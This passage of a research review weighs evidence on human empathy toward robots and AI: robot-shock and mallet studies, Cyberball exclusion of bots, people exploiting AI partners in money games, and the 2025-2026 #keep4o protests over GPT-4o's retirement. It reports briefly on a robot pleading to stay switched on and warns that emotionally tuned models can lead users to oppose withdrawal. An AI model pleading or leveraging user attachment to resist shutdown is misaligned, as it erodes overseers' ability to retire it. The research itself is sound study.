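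Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university taught the robot word combinations. Each time it made a mistake, they had to give it a shock 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms more and more and protested with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "Please, please stop." When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times.

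All 20 participants went to 450 volts with the robot learner, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human learner. If each participant had only a 40% chance of going that far, the probability of all 20 doing so would be about one in 90 million, so the small sample is not the main weakness of the comparison.

The main weakness is that Bartneck and Hu did not test a human learner themselves and instead used Milgram's figures, which came from another country and another generation. Their participants may have heard of Milgram's experiment and guessed that the shocks were fake. They may also have reasoned that a university was unlikely to let them ruin its robot. The experimenter had also told them at the start that they must continue even if the robot refused, so they were prepared for its refusal. The gap between 40% and 100% is so large that the kind of victim probably accounts for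 some of it, but we can't say how much.

Bartneck and Hu also report that participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. Slater and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a virtual character as the learner. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) describe the participants as reacting as if they were shocking real people, yet Bartneck and Hu report that 17 of the 20 gave the character the strongest shock.

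Rosenthal-von der Pütten's volunteers felt for a robot, but they only had to watch. Bartneck and Hu's volunteers tortured a robot while an experimenter in the room told them to go on. The studies measured different things, and both groups could have felt equally sorry for the robot, although Küster and colleagues think the results contradict each other.

In their next experiment, Bartneck and Hu asked participants to do something they could not dismiss as fake. Twenty-five design students each led a cheap crawling robot around with a flashlight. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said, "You must now kill the robot", supposedly to stop it from passing its genes on to the next generation.

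Some students said they felt for the robot, and others called the killing wrong. One "didn't like to kill the poor boy", another said "The robot is innocent", and a third said "This is inhumane!" Still, the students damaged all 25 robots and broke at least one piece off 17 of them. Most of the students caught on camera giggled or laughed as they did it. Bartneck and Hu interpreted the laughter as a sign of strain, because Milgram's volunteers had laughed too. One of those volunteers later described his giggling as a reaction to "a totally impossible situation".

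The students hit a robot that followed the light badly about three times as often as one that followed it well. Bartneck and Hu suggest that the cleverer robot seemed more alive, but they warn against concluding much from the number of blows, because a student who pitied the robot might kill it with one hard blow to spare it suffering or tap it gently several times to limit the damage. The researchers had meant to time how long each student hesitated, but a faulty camera lost the sound for two thirds of them.

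### A bug called Frank

Darling and colleagues measured how long people hesitated before hitting a robot. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and showed each one a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect. The robot ran around for some participants and lay still for others. Some participants also read a story about it. The experimenter then fixed the robot to a board and told participants to hit it with a mallet.

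One group read a story that gave the robot a name and a personality: "This is Frank. Frank is really friendly but he gets distracted easily." In the story, Frank also liked the colour red and had recently played with some other bugs. A second group read a story that called the robot "this object" and described only its experiences, such as getting out of the building the week before and behaving oddly ever since. A third group read nothing.

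The researchers started the clock when the experimenter finished the instruction and stopped it when the mallet came down. If someone had misheard and asked for clarification, they restarted the clock after the answer, but a question such as "Will it hurt him?" counted as hesitation. For people who refused to strike, they used a time one second longer than the longest recorded wait. This makes the averages somewhat arbitrary but had no effect on the statistical tests, which used only the order of the times.

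People waited 5.44 seconds on average after the story about Frank, 6.06 seconds after the story about the object's experiences, and 3.53 seconds when they heard no story. The robot's movement made no significant difference overall, although the researchers had expected people to hesitate more if it moved like a living thing. The stories seem to have made people wait longer mainly when the robot lay still.

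| Average hesitation in seconds | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moved | 5.05 | 4.44 |
| Robot lay still | 6.45 | 2.58 |

Darling and colleagues are unsure why. Some participants disliked insects, so the robot's scuttling may have made them more eager to hit it. The movement may also have disappointed people who had just read that the robot was friendly and had a favourite colour, and then saw a toy bumping into walls.

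The switch-off experiments left it unclear whether people hesitate out of empathy, and this experiment helps with that question. After using the mallet or refusing to, participants filled in a questionnaire that included a measure of empathic concern. This is a tendency to feel compassion for others, which is closer to sympathy than to sharing a feeling. The more compassionate half of the participants waited 6.39 seconds and the other half 3.55. Two other tendencies the questionnaire measured, identifying with fictional characters and becoming upset when others are suffering, made no significant difference.

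Among the roughly 50 people who saw a motionless robot, those with more empathic concern hesitated longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). This pattern is hard to explain by carefulness with the laboratory's property alone, because compassionate people who were worried about breaking the robot should have waited longer with or without a story. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing where the stories had most effect, and people who had just hesitated may have described themselves as more compassionate because of it. Even so, the pattern is better evidence of sympathy than a delay by itself, such as the ten seconds that Horstmann's participants took to switch off Nao.

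The effect on behaviour was small, however. Compassionate participants who heard a story about the robot hesitated a few seconds longer before striking it, and the paper does not report how many people refused.

### Paying a price to spare a robot

People who hurt a robot because an experimenter tells them to may mainly be showing obedience. Marieke Wieringa gave people an alternative in her doctoral research, which is described in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* and is separate from her experiments with the story about George. Some participants watched videos of people treating robots well or badly, and others had to shake a robot violently themselves. Sometimes the robot did not respond, and sometimes it made pitiful sounds or gave other signs of pain.

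People felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that showed distress, and were less willing to shake it again. In one test, the longer they shook the robot, the less time they had to spend on a boring task. Most people were willing to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task instead.

This is a stronger test than hesitation, because people gave up something of their own, if only a little time, to avoid hurting the robot. It also suggests why Bartneck and Hu's robot got no mercy when it begged for it. Participants in that experiment had to defy someone in authority to spare the robot, whereas Wieringa's only had to put up with some boredom. (The university's account gives no sample sizes or percentages, so we can't tell how many people changed their choice.)

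Participants may have chosen the boring task partly to stop the whimpering, which is unpleasant to hear. Their guilt suggests that this was not their only motive, but a robot with an equally annoying and unemotional alarm would be a useful control. It would also help to know how people would treat a human in the same situation. Most people would presumably not shake a stranger to get out of a dull task, even if the stranger kept quiet. If so, people are by default much more willing to mistreat a robot than a person, though a few sounds from the robot can reduce that willingness.

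### Stepping in for a robot

A bystander can also choose whether to stop someone else from hurting a machine. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) had participants witness the abuse of a robot that either responded emotionally, briefly shut down, or showed no reaction.

Participants reported the most distress when the robot shut down. More of them said they had intervened when it reacted emotionally than when it did not react. However, more people physically moved the robot in response to the abuse when it did not react.

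More people moved the robot that showed no reaction, which a researcher would have missed by only asking them whether they had intervened. People who said they had stepped in for the emotional robot may have spoken up instead of moving it. Perhaps a robot that protests also seems able to look after itself, while one that just sits there seems to need somebody to pick it up.

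## Excluding or exploiting an AI player in laboratory games

In Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, people can side with a mistreated player without confronting anyone, whereas a bystander who defends a robot may have to confront the person hurting it. In games played for money, researchers can also put a human and a machine in the same position and see which one people treat better.

### Leaving a bot out of a ball game

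Psychologists study ostracism with Cyberball, a game in which cartoon figures throw a ball to one another and whoever has the ball decides who gets it next. Participants usually believe that they are playing with other people online, but a computer program controls the other players. To make participants feel rejected, the program stops throwing to them after the first two tosses. More than 19,500 people had played the game by the time of *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, the rejection affects people just as much when they know that a computer controls the other players.

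Participants can also watch the other players exclude someone else. *Vicarious ostracism* lists nine experiments in which observers recognised the victim's distress and felt ostracised themselves, especially if they were empathetic or imagined themselves in the victim's place. Brogan writes in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* that observers also tend to throw the ball to the victim more often and to dislike whoever excludes the victim.

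In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) made an AI agent the excluded player. They told 244 adults aged 18 to 62 that they would play with a bot and another human. *What's The Danger Of Humans Empathizing With AI?* (Tomasi, 2024) reports that both were software. In some games, the supposed human threw the ball to the bot a fair number of times. In others, the supposed human threw only to the participant, so the bot got the ball only if the participant threw it.

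Zhou and colleagues measured compensation by where participants threw the ball. With two other players, someone with no preference would throw to each about half the time. Participants who saw the human leave the bot out threw to the bot most of the time and reported more sympathy for it.

The throws are weaker evidence of sympathy than the reports. Participants may have thrown to the AI out of a habit of including everyone, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret the result, in line with the media equation. A few may have wanted a livelier game, since the human always threw the ball straight back.

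Younger participants were less likely to compensate the bot, and older ones were more likely to see its treatment as unfair. Perhaps people become more attentive to exclusion as they age, or people who grew up with talking software are less inclined to respond to it socially. If the second explanation is right, this kind of compensation will become rarer. An experiment that tests everyone at one time can't distinguish between the two.

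Participants did not think worse of the human for leaving the bot out, though people usually do when the victim is human. Zhou told Tomasi that participants therefore did not consciously equate the bot's experience with a rejected person's. That interpretation seems reasonable, although the excluder was also throwing every ball to the participant, which may have made the excluder harder to dislike.

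The experiment had no group that watched a human victim, so Zhou and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier studies. The set-ups can differ a good deal. For example, *Transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (tVNS) does not increase prosocial behavior in Cyberball* describes a version in which participants played with three supposed peers, saw the victim's name and picture, and had a fair round before the unfair ones began.

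A ban is also a form of exclusion, so the result gives some idea of how onlookers might react when a platform bans an AI agent. They may feel sorry for the agent and be kind to it where they can, but not blame the moderator. This would count against Suleyman's forecast, because people who campaign for the rights of AI agents presumably need to think that somebody is wronging the agents.

But the bot in Cyberball had done nothing wrong, whereas moderators usually ban an agent for breaking a rule. People who make up for an undeserved exclusion may accept a deserved one. Participants could also reverse the exclusion themselves by throwing the bot the ball, while a user who disagrees with a platform's ban can usually only complain, which takes more effort and may achieve nothing. Brogan adds that people normally deal with AI agents through speech or text, so playing ball with one may have felt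 strange to some participants.

### Taking an AI partner's money

People were much less considerate when they could make money at a machine's expense. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with online workers in the United States, using five games. The experiments tested two explanations for earlier findings that people cooperate less with machines than with humans. People might expect a machine to be selfish and protect themselves by being selfish first, or they might expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that.

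The Trust game shows how they separated the two explanations. Two players play once for points worth two cents each. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

Sharing costs the second player 30 points, or 60 cents, and gives the partner 70 points, or $1.40. The second player knows that the partner has cooperated, so they have no reason to be selfish out of distrust. The first player has to decide without knowing whether the second will share. If the second player shares with probability *p*, trusting them earns the first player 70*p* points on average. This beats the certain 30 points from not trusting them only if *p* is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

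Second players shared the points in 55 of 73 cases (75%) when a human partner had trusted them, but in only 26 of 77 (34%) when an AI had. Yet the second players had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, with 83% predicting that an AI partner would trust them and 79% that a human partner would.

At these rates, a human first player who trusted the second player would earn about 53 points on average, and an AI first player would earn about 24. The AI would do better to end the game and take 30 points. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from how people treat them may become less cooperative.

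In three of the other games, both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get 30 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Chicken has the same payoffs, except that two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each, a defector always gets 50, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

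| Game and role | Effect of cooperating on own earnings if the partner cooperates | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | lose 30 points | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | lose 30 points | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | lose 30 points | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, last move | lose $1 | 43% | 22% |
| Trust, first player | gain 40 points | 74% | 78% |
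| Stag Hunt | gain 50 points | 86% | 80% |

People treated the AI significantly worse in the first four rows, where cooperation cost them money, but not in the last two, where cooperation was profitable. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative AI finishes 50 points ahead of it but earns 50 fewer than by cooperating. Few players made that choice, which helps to rule out the idea that people mainly want to beat machines.

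Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to remove a selfish motive for trust. In the Trust game, the first player hopes to earn 70 points instead of 30, so the second player may feel they owe nothing in return. In the Reciprocity game, the partner takes a risk that can benefit only the participant. The participant then chooses between $1 each, and $2 for themselves and nothing for the partner. When an AI had taken this risk, 22% of participants shared with it, compared with 43% when the partner was human.

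### Less guilt

People who took the whole $2 from an AI reported significantly less guilt than people who took it from a human. This supports the premise that people feel less for machines, and it may explain why they exploited the AI more. In the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, people who exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who exploited an AI rated theirs at 0.7. Most of them don't seem to have felt very guilty in either case, so the claim in the paper's highlights that people feel guilty when they exploit humans but not when they exploit AI agents seems too strong.

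But these averages may understate the difference. Only 18 of the second players in the Trust game exploited a human, and people willing to do that are probably less prone to guilt than most. The 51 who exploited an AI must have included many who would have shared with a human.

People might keep the money for reasons other than low empathy. An AI has no use for $1.40, so someone could care about its welfare and still see no point in paying it. Karpus and colleagues partly tested this in four further experiments with 636 people. They told half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and told the others nothing about how it reasoned. Both groups exploited the AI in the Trust game, though the effect was weaker in Chicken. An unnamed institution may not arouse much sympathy either, so people might behave better towards an agent that was visibly spending a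 particular person's savings.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may not regard a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A human partner may have resisted the temptation to act selfishly, while an AI may seem to be following its program. On this explanation, people think they owe the AI nothing because they see too little agency in it, whatever they believe about its feelings.

The AI partners in these games had also behaved well. People who exploit a cooperative machine might not be especially keen to punish a harmful one, and people in the retaliation experiments Dolan describes were not especially keen to do so.

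### Japan and the United States

How little people feel for machines may vary by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the earlier American players with 600 people in Japan who had played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Trust game, 56% of second players in Japan shared with an AI, compared with 34% in the United States. With human partners, the figures were 66% in Japan and 75% in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people in Japan cooperated with humans and AI at nearly the same rate (41% and 42%).

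Karpus and colleagues write that people in Japan don't exploit AI agents, but their data can't establish this. Among people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% in Japan cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The gap was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The data better support the conclusion that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, mainly because of results from the Trust game. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had found that people in both countries cooperated less with machines, although the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face could reduce this bias.

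People who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt in Japan than in the United States, averaging 2.5 out of 6 compared with 0.7. In Japan, they felt about as guilty after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a human. This fits the idea that guilt holds people back from exploiting a partner, but the researchers asked about guilt only after the game, so they can't show that expecting to feel guilty made anyone cooperate. Karpus and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as that people in Japan may care more about their reputation, even with machines, or may more readily imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings.

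They also cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. If this belief explains their guilt, the second premise of the argument from low empathy holds more strongly in some countries than in others.

### The pooled evidence

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an agent that played the same role and performed equally well. The agents included robots, virtual characters and chatbots.

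Each difference is given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative value means people showed less of the response towards the agent. The 95% interval gives the range of average differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Response | *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
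|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily acting to benefit someone else, such as by sharing money. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means the average person dealing with an agent is less generous than about 74% of people dealing with a human. Moral engagement includes moral acts and intentions, and feelings of guilt. Both estimates come from fewer than ten studies, but those studies largely agree.

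The tiny difference in strategic economic behaviour may be consistent with the algorithm exploitation experiments, because economic games include many decisions in which cooperation is also in the player's own interest. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in such decisions. Averaging them with decisions where generosity costs money can make a real difference look very small.

People also attributed less responsibility to agents, but this depended on the method. In online studies where participants imagined an interaction, *g* was −0.63. In the three laboratory studies with a real-time interaction, it was −0.19, with an interval that included zero. People may therefore hold a machine less responsible when they imagine an interaction than when they actually interact with it.

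The review also allows a rough answer to the question the Cyberball experiment left open. Zhou and colleagues note that people compensated the excluded bot less than participants in earlier studies compensated human victims, for whom the effect was large. The comparison is across separate experiments, but it fits the pooled result for prosocial behaviour.

None of the 146 studies used generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. Most of the agents ran on older software or had a human secretly controlling them, and most participants met them only once. People may behave differently towards an assistant they have talked with every day for a year.

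### Helping a chatbot that makes mistakes

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* is a little closer than the money games to the case of a misbehaving agent, because its chatbot did its job badly. The 244 participants labelled 20 pictures with the chatbot's help, for example deciding whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 pictures and the wrong one for the last eight. A picture counted as a success only if both the participant and the chatbot got it right, so the chatbot's mistakes also worsened the participant's results.

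Afterwards the chatbot apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. The researchers varied whether it had a human-like identity, how much emotion it expressed, and whether it used the text equivalent of facial expressions. All three made people more likely to offer it emotional support. The human-like identity and the emotional language also made them more willing to give it practical help.

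People who dealt with a chatbot that had either of those two features reported more empathy for it, and people with more empathy were more supportive. The researchers conclude that empathy explains part of the effect. This is plausible, but they measured empathy without varying it separately, so something else, such as liking the chatbot, could have increased both empathy and support.

The chatbot apologised to everyone, so we don't know how people would have treated one that made the same mistakes without apologising. The study also had no human partner who mislabelled the same eight pictures, so we can't tell whether people were as kind to the chatbot as they would have been to a person.

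### Sympathy that costs nothing

People threw the ball to an excluded bot and comforted a failing chatbot, but most American second players in the Trust game kept all the money when an AI had trusted them. These findings could both be true if people have some sympathy for machines but not much. A throw in Cyberball costs nothing, so a little sympathy is enough to make people include the bot, whereas playing fair in the Trust game costs 60 cents.

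If a player counts each point their partner receives as worth *w* points of their own, they will share in the Trust game when 70*w* is greater than 30, so *w* must be above about 0.43. In Cyberball, any *w* above zero is enough for them to throw the ball to an excluded partner. Someone who gives a human partner a weight of 0.5 and a machine a weight of 0.2 would share with the human and take the machine's 70 points, but would still throw the ball to a bot that nobody else was playing with.

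The same calculation predicts that people will share less in the Reciprocity game, where each dollar given to the partner costs a full dollar, so sharing requires a *w* above 1. They did share less, with humans and AI alike. However, 43% still shared with a human, and it seems unlikely that so many people care more about a stranger's money than their own. Many of them probably felt they ought to repay a kindness, a motive that *w* leaves out.

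Besides cost, the games differ in who treats the bot unfairly. In Cyberball, participants saw somebody else do it, and people may be readier to correct another person's unfairness than to give up an advantage of their own. A direct test would be to charge participants a few cents for each throw to an excluded player, and compare how soon they stop when that player is a bot and when it is a human. If they stopped sooner for the bot, we would know that their sympathy for it was weaker, and by roughly how much.

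People will sometimes put up with tedium out of sympathy for a machine. Wieringa's participants did a boring task to avoid shaking a robot that made pitiful sounds. The AI partners in the money games gave no sign of minding how they were treated, so an AI agent that pleads convincingly might persuade people to give up more than those partners did. But keeping a harmful agent running can cost its owner far more than 60 cents, while a bystander can object to its shutdown without losing any money.

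## The retirement of GPT-4o and the users who opposed it

Thousands of people objected in 2025 and 2026 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Users who wanted it back wrote tens of thousands of public posts, which give some idea of why people resist someone else's decision to shut a model down. GPT-4o was hardly an AI agent in the strict sense, though, because it mostly held conversations, and OpenAI did not present its retirement as a punishment.

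### Two attempts to withdraw the model

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch. Users had no warning, and within hours they were protesting on X and Reddit, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Daily Dot, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked on how attached some people were to specific models and said that suddenly removing the old ones had been a mistake. Paying subscribers had GPT-4o back within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

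The dispute continued while the model was available. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu quotes a November post in which an OpenAI employee known online as Roon called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added "I hope it dies soon". The protesters' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) says that Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, and that he said in October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o.

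On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users complained about getting only two weeks' notice and planned street protests in San Francisco and other cities. A petition to save the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to make their own replacement.

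GPT-4o remained available elsewhere, however. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, and that developers could still use it through the API, which lets other companies' software connect to OpenAI's models. The version closest to the one people had talked to in ChatGPT left the API on 17 February. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API altogether.

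### OpenAI's reasons and the lawsuits

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring GPT-4o would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

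That 0.1% could be 800,000 people, which Clubic estimates by assuming that ChatGPT had 800 million users. The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that free users had to move to GPT-5.2. The protesters accused OpenAI of counting free users to make the number look small. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

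OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over the model. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. In several of the cases, according to Clubic, people had talked to the model at length about their plans to kill themselves.

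The OECD entry describes the retirement as a response to these harms, but its summary is AI-generated, and OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the lawsuits nor any harm. A company defending itself in court has good reason not to publicly link such a decision to the lawsuits, so the omission is weak evidence that they had no influence.

The lawsuits make the case more relevant to harmful agents, since users were defending a model alleged to have contributed to deaths. But many of them did not accept the allegation. The #keep4o press release rejects the description of GPT-4o as "emotionally dangerous" and presents the model as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people. The protest therefore can't show that people will defend a machine they believe has caused harm.

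### How many posts expressed attachment

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed the first wave of protest using 1,482 English-language posts that included the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained, and a post could contain several.

Accounts of Lai's study give different figures for attachment because they use different categories for the same posts. Lai reports in the main text that about 27% of posts expressed relational attachment. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in Wired, says that over 33% called the chatbot more than a tool and 22% called it a companion.

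| Category | What the post did | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment | Fitted at least one of a group of themes, such as companionship or one-sided emotional bonding | 402 | 27% |
| More than a tool | Expressed feelings to the model or expected it to understand them | 489 | 33% |
| Companionship | Treated the model as a genuine companion or partner | 334 | 23% |
| Dependence for work or other tasks | Described the model as part of a routine or a source of productivity | 192 | 13% |

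The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some posts more than once. The second row is larger than the first, so at least 87 posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool without counting as relational attachment. Lai's appendix nevertheless lists the second row's theme under relationships, so her grouping isn't entirely consistent. Fifty-nine percent of the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

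Any of these figures would support the claim that many protesters were attached to GPT-4o. But people can be attached to a companion mainly because of what it does for them. One user wrote, "He brings me comfort and calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed." This is a reason to miss GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether the user thought the retirement would be bad for GPT-4o.

### Grief, anger and concern for the model

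People who opposed the retirement could have had at least three motives: grief over their own loss, anger that OpenAI had broken a promise, or concern about what would happen to the model.

A hypothetical offer separates these motives. Suppose OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-4o running forever on a private server where nobody could talk to it. A grieving user would gain nothing from this, and an angry customer would still want an apology or a refund. Only a person worried about the model itself would have much reason to accept. (Some developers have in fact promised to preserve the files of retired models, though a stored file does not run.)

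Grief is easy to find in the posts. In Lai's sample, one user called the removal traumatic "cause I lost my digital friend", and another wished for a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot they had named "Hugh". Before the second removal, a user told the technology site TechRadar, "I'm losing one of the most important people in my life", which the site used as the article's title. All three users describe their own loss.

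Many users were angry in the way customers are when a company withdraws something they have paid for. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, a petition with about 1,200 signatures, argues that "the choice of which model to use should remain with the user". The larger petition praised a "unique and irreplaceable user experience", according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*.

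Lai tested whether posts that expressed anger about losing a choice were also more likely to talk about rights. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language of coercion, such as "forced" or "yanked away", 52% also demanded rights, consent or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no language about lost choice. Language of grief and friendship was about equally common in both groups (13% and 14%), which suggests that anger at the company was more than a by-product of grief.

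The 52% is only 16 posts, however, and Lai calls the result suggestive. Her word lists may also have produced part of the result. "Removed without consent" is one of her examples of coercive language, and "consent" is one of her examples of a claim to rights, so a single phrase might count as both. The #keep4o press release nevertheless claims that her analysis "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable.

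Wu studied a longer period, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts by their reasons for keeping GPT-4o and by their demands. Some of Wu's categories correspond roughly to the three motives.

| Motive | Closest category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief at one's own loss | Gave trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason | 8,403 | 37% of posts with a reason |
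| Anger at the company | Demanded that the provider explain itself or take responsibility | 12,748 | 46% of posts with a demand |
| Concern for the model | Made a claim about the rights or welfare of humans, users or AI | 3,371 | 12% of posts with a demand |

The last row, about 6% of the posts clear enough to classify, gives a rough upper limit on the share that explicitly made demands for the model's sake. An unknown part of that 6% concerned the rights of people. For example, a post about users' "digital sovereignty" would count even if its author thought of GPT-4o as only a tool.

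The limit is only rough because the classification could have missed some posts. A user who wrote "don't kill 4o" out of concern for the model would probably be counted among the people demanding access. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute. Wu has checked the classification of reasons, using a sample of 200 posts and one human reader, but has not yet checked the classification of demands.

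### Signs of concern for the machine

Some posts do sound like concern for a machine. In one that Lai reproduces, a user asks people not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Another reads "We all want to live. Find a place for everyone!" It is hard to know how literally these users meant what they wrote.

Talk of death is weak evidence by itself of empathy for the model. OpenAI asked for a eulogy, Roon hoped that GPT-4o would die, and another employee publicly invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a beach, according to the #keep4o press release. None of them seems to have believed that the model was about to suffer. Similarly, the user whose plea gave Lai's paper its title asked OpenAI not to "kill the only model that still feels human". The user's stated reason was how the model felt to them.

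In their press release, the protesters demand renewed access to GPT-4o, publication of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a public apology. They describe the model as a "cognitive asset" and an accessibility tool. They also complain that an OpenAI employee wrote "Poor 5.1" about a newer model while mocking a paying subscriber. Their objection to sympathy for a model suggests that the movement was not devoted to model welfare, although its main complaint here was about the mockery.

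Many protesters were not comforted that GPT-4o was still running in the API. PiunikaWeb called this "cold comfort" for people who had formed emotional connections with the model in ChatGPT or built their ways of working around it. Their lack of relief doesn't necessarily mean that the model's survival wasn't their main concern. The version they knew best disappeared from the API within days, and someone who saw that version as a distinct individual could consistently mourn it while other versions kept running.

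Some users may also have hidden their concern for the model to avoid stigma. In Wu's data, 13% of posts with a demand objected to stigma, such as the portrayal of users as addicted or delusional. People who already feel that the public thinks they are mad have an incentive to talk about consumer rights rather than a chatbot's suffering. The posts contain little explicit concern for the model, but they may understate how much users felt.

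The evidence therefore gives limited support to Suleyman's forecast that people will campaign for the welfare of AI. People organised across countries to keep a model running, but most of the reasons they gave were about themselves or OpenAI. This difference may not matter much to a company that wants to switch a model off, because users who only want their own companion back can resist as much as users who think it can feel pain.

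*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, treats the movement as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Wu's data fit that only partly, because 28% of the posts that gave a reason said no other model was an adequate substitute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Nao asked to stay on, but a model could have this effect without asking. According to the #keep4o press release, OpenAI had even instructed GPT-4o to tell users that the transition was positive and safe.

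### Users who did not post

None of this shows what most users of GPT-4o felt. People who were mildly sorry, or who hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. Wu's sample is much larger, with 6,270 accounts, but if GPT-4o really had 800,000 daily users, the sample would cover less than 1% of them even if every account belonged to a daily user.

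People on X also write for an audience, and both authors warn against inferring feelings from public posts. A user may exaggerate their grief to pressure OpenAI. Others may have grieved in private, so the majority's silence doesn't prove they were indifferent.

In the movement's own survey, 75% of the 604 participants said GPT-4o had increased their real-world connections. Campaigners for the model ran the survey and participants chose whether to answer, so it has the same self-selection problem as the posts. OpenAI's 0.1% figure avoids that problem, but it only measures which model people selected. Someone might choose GPT-5.2 for its accuracy and still feel sad about losing GPT-4o. To measure such feelings, researchers would have to question a random sample of users before and after a retirement.

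### Companions that changed or disappeared

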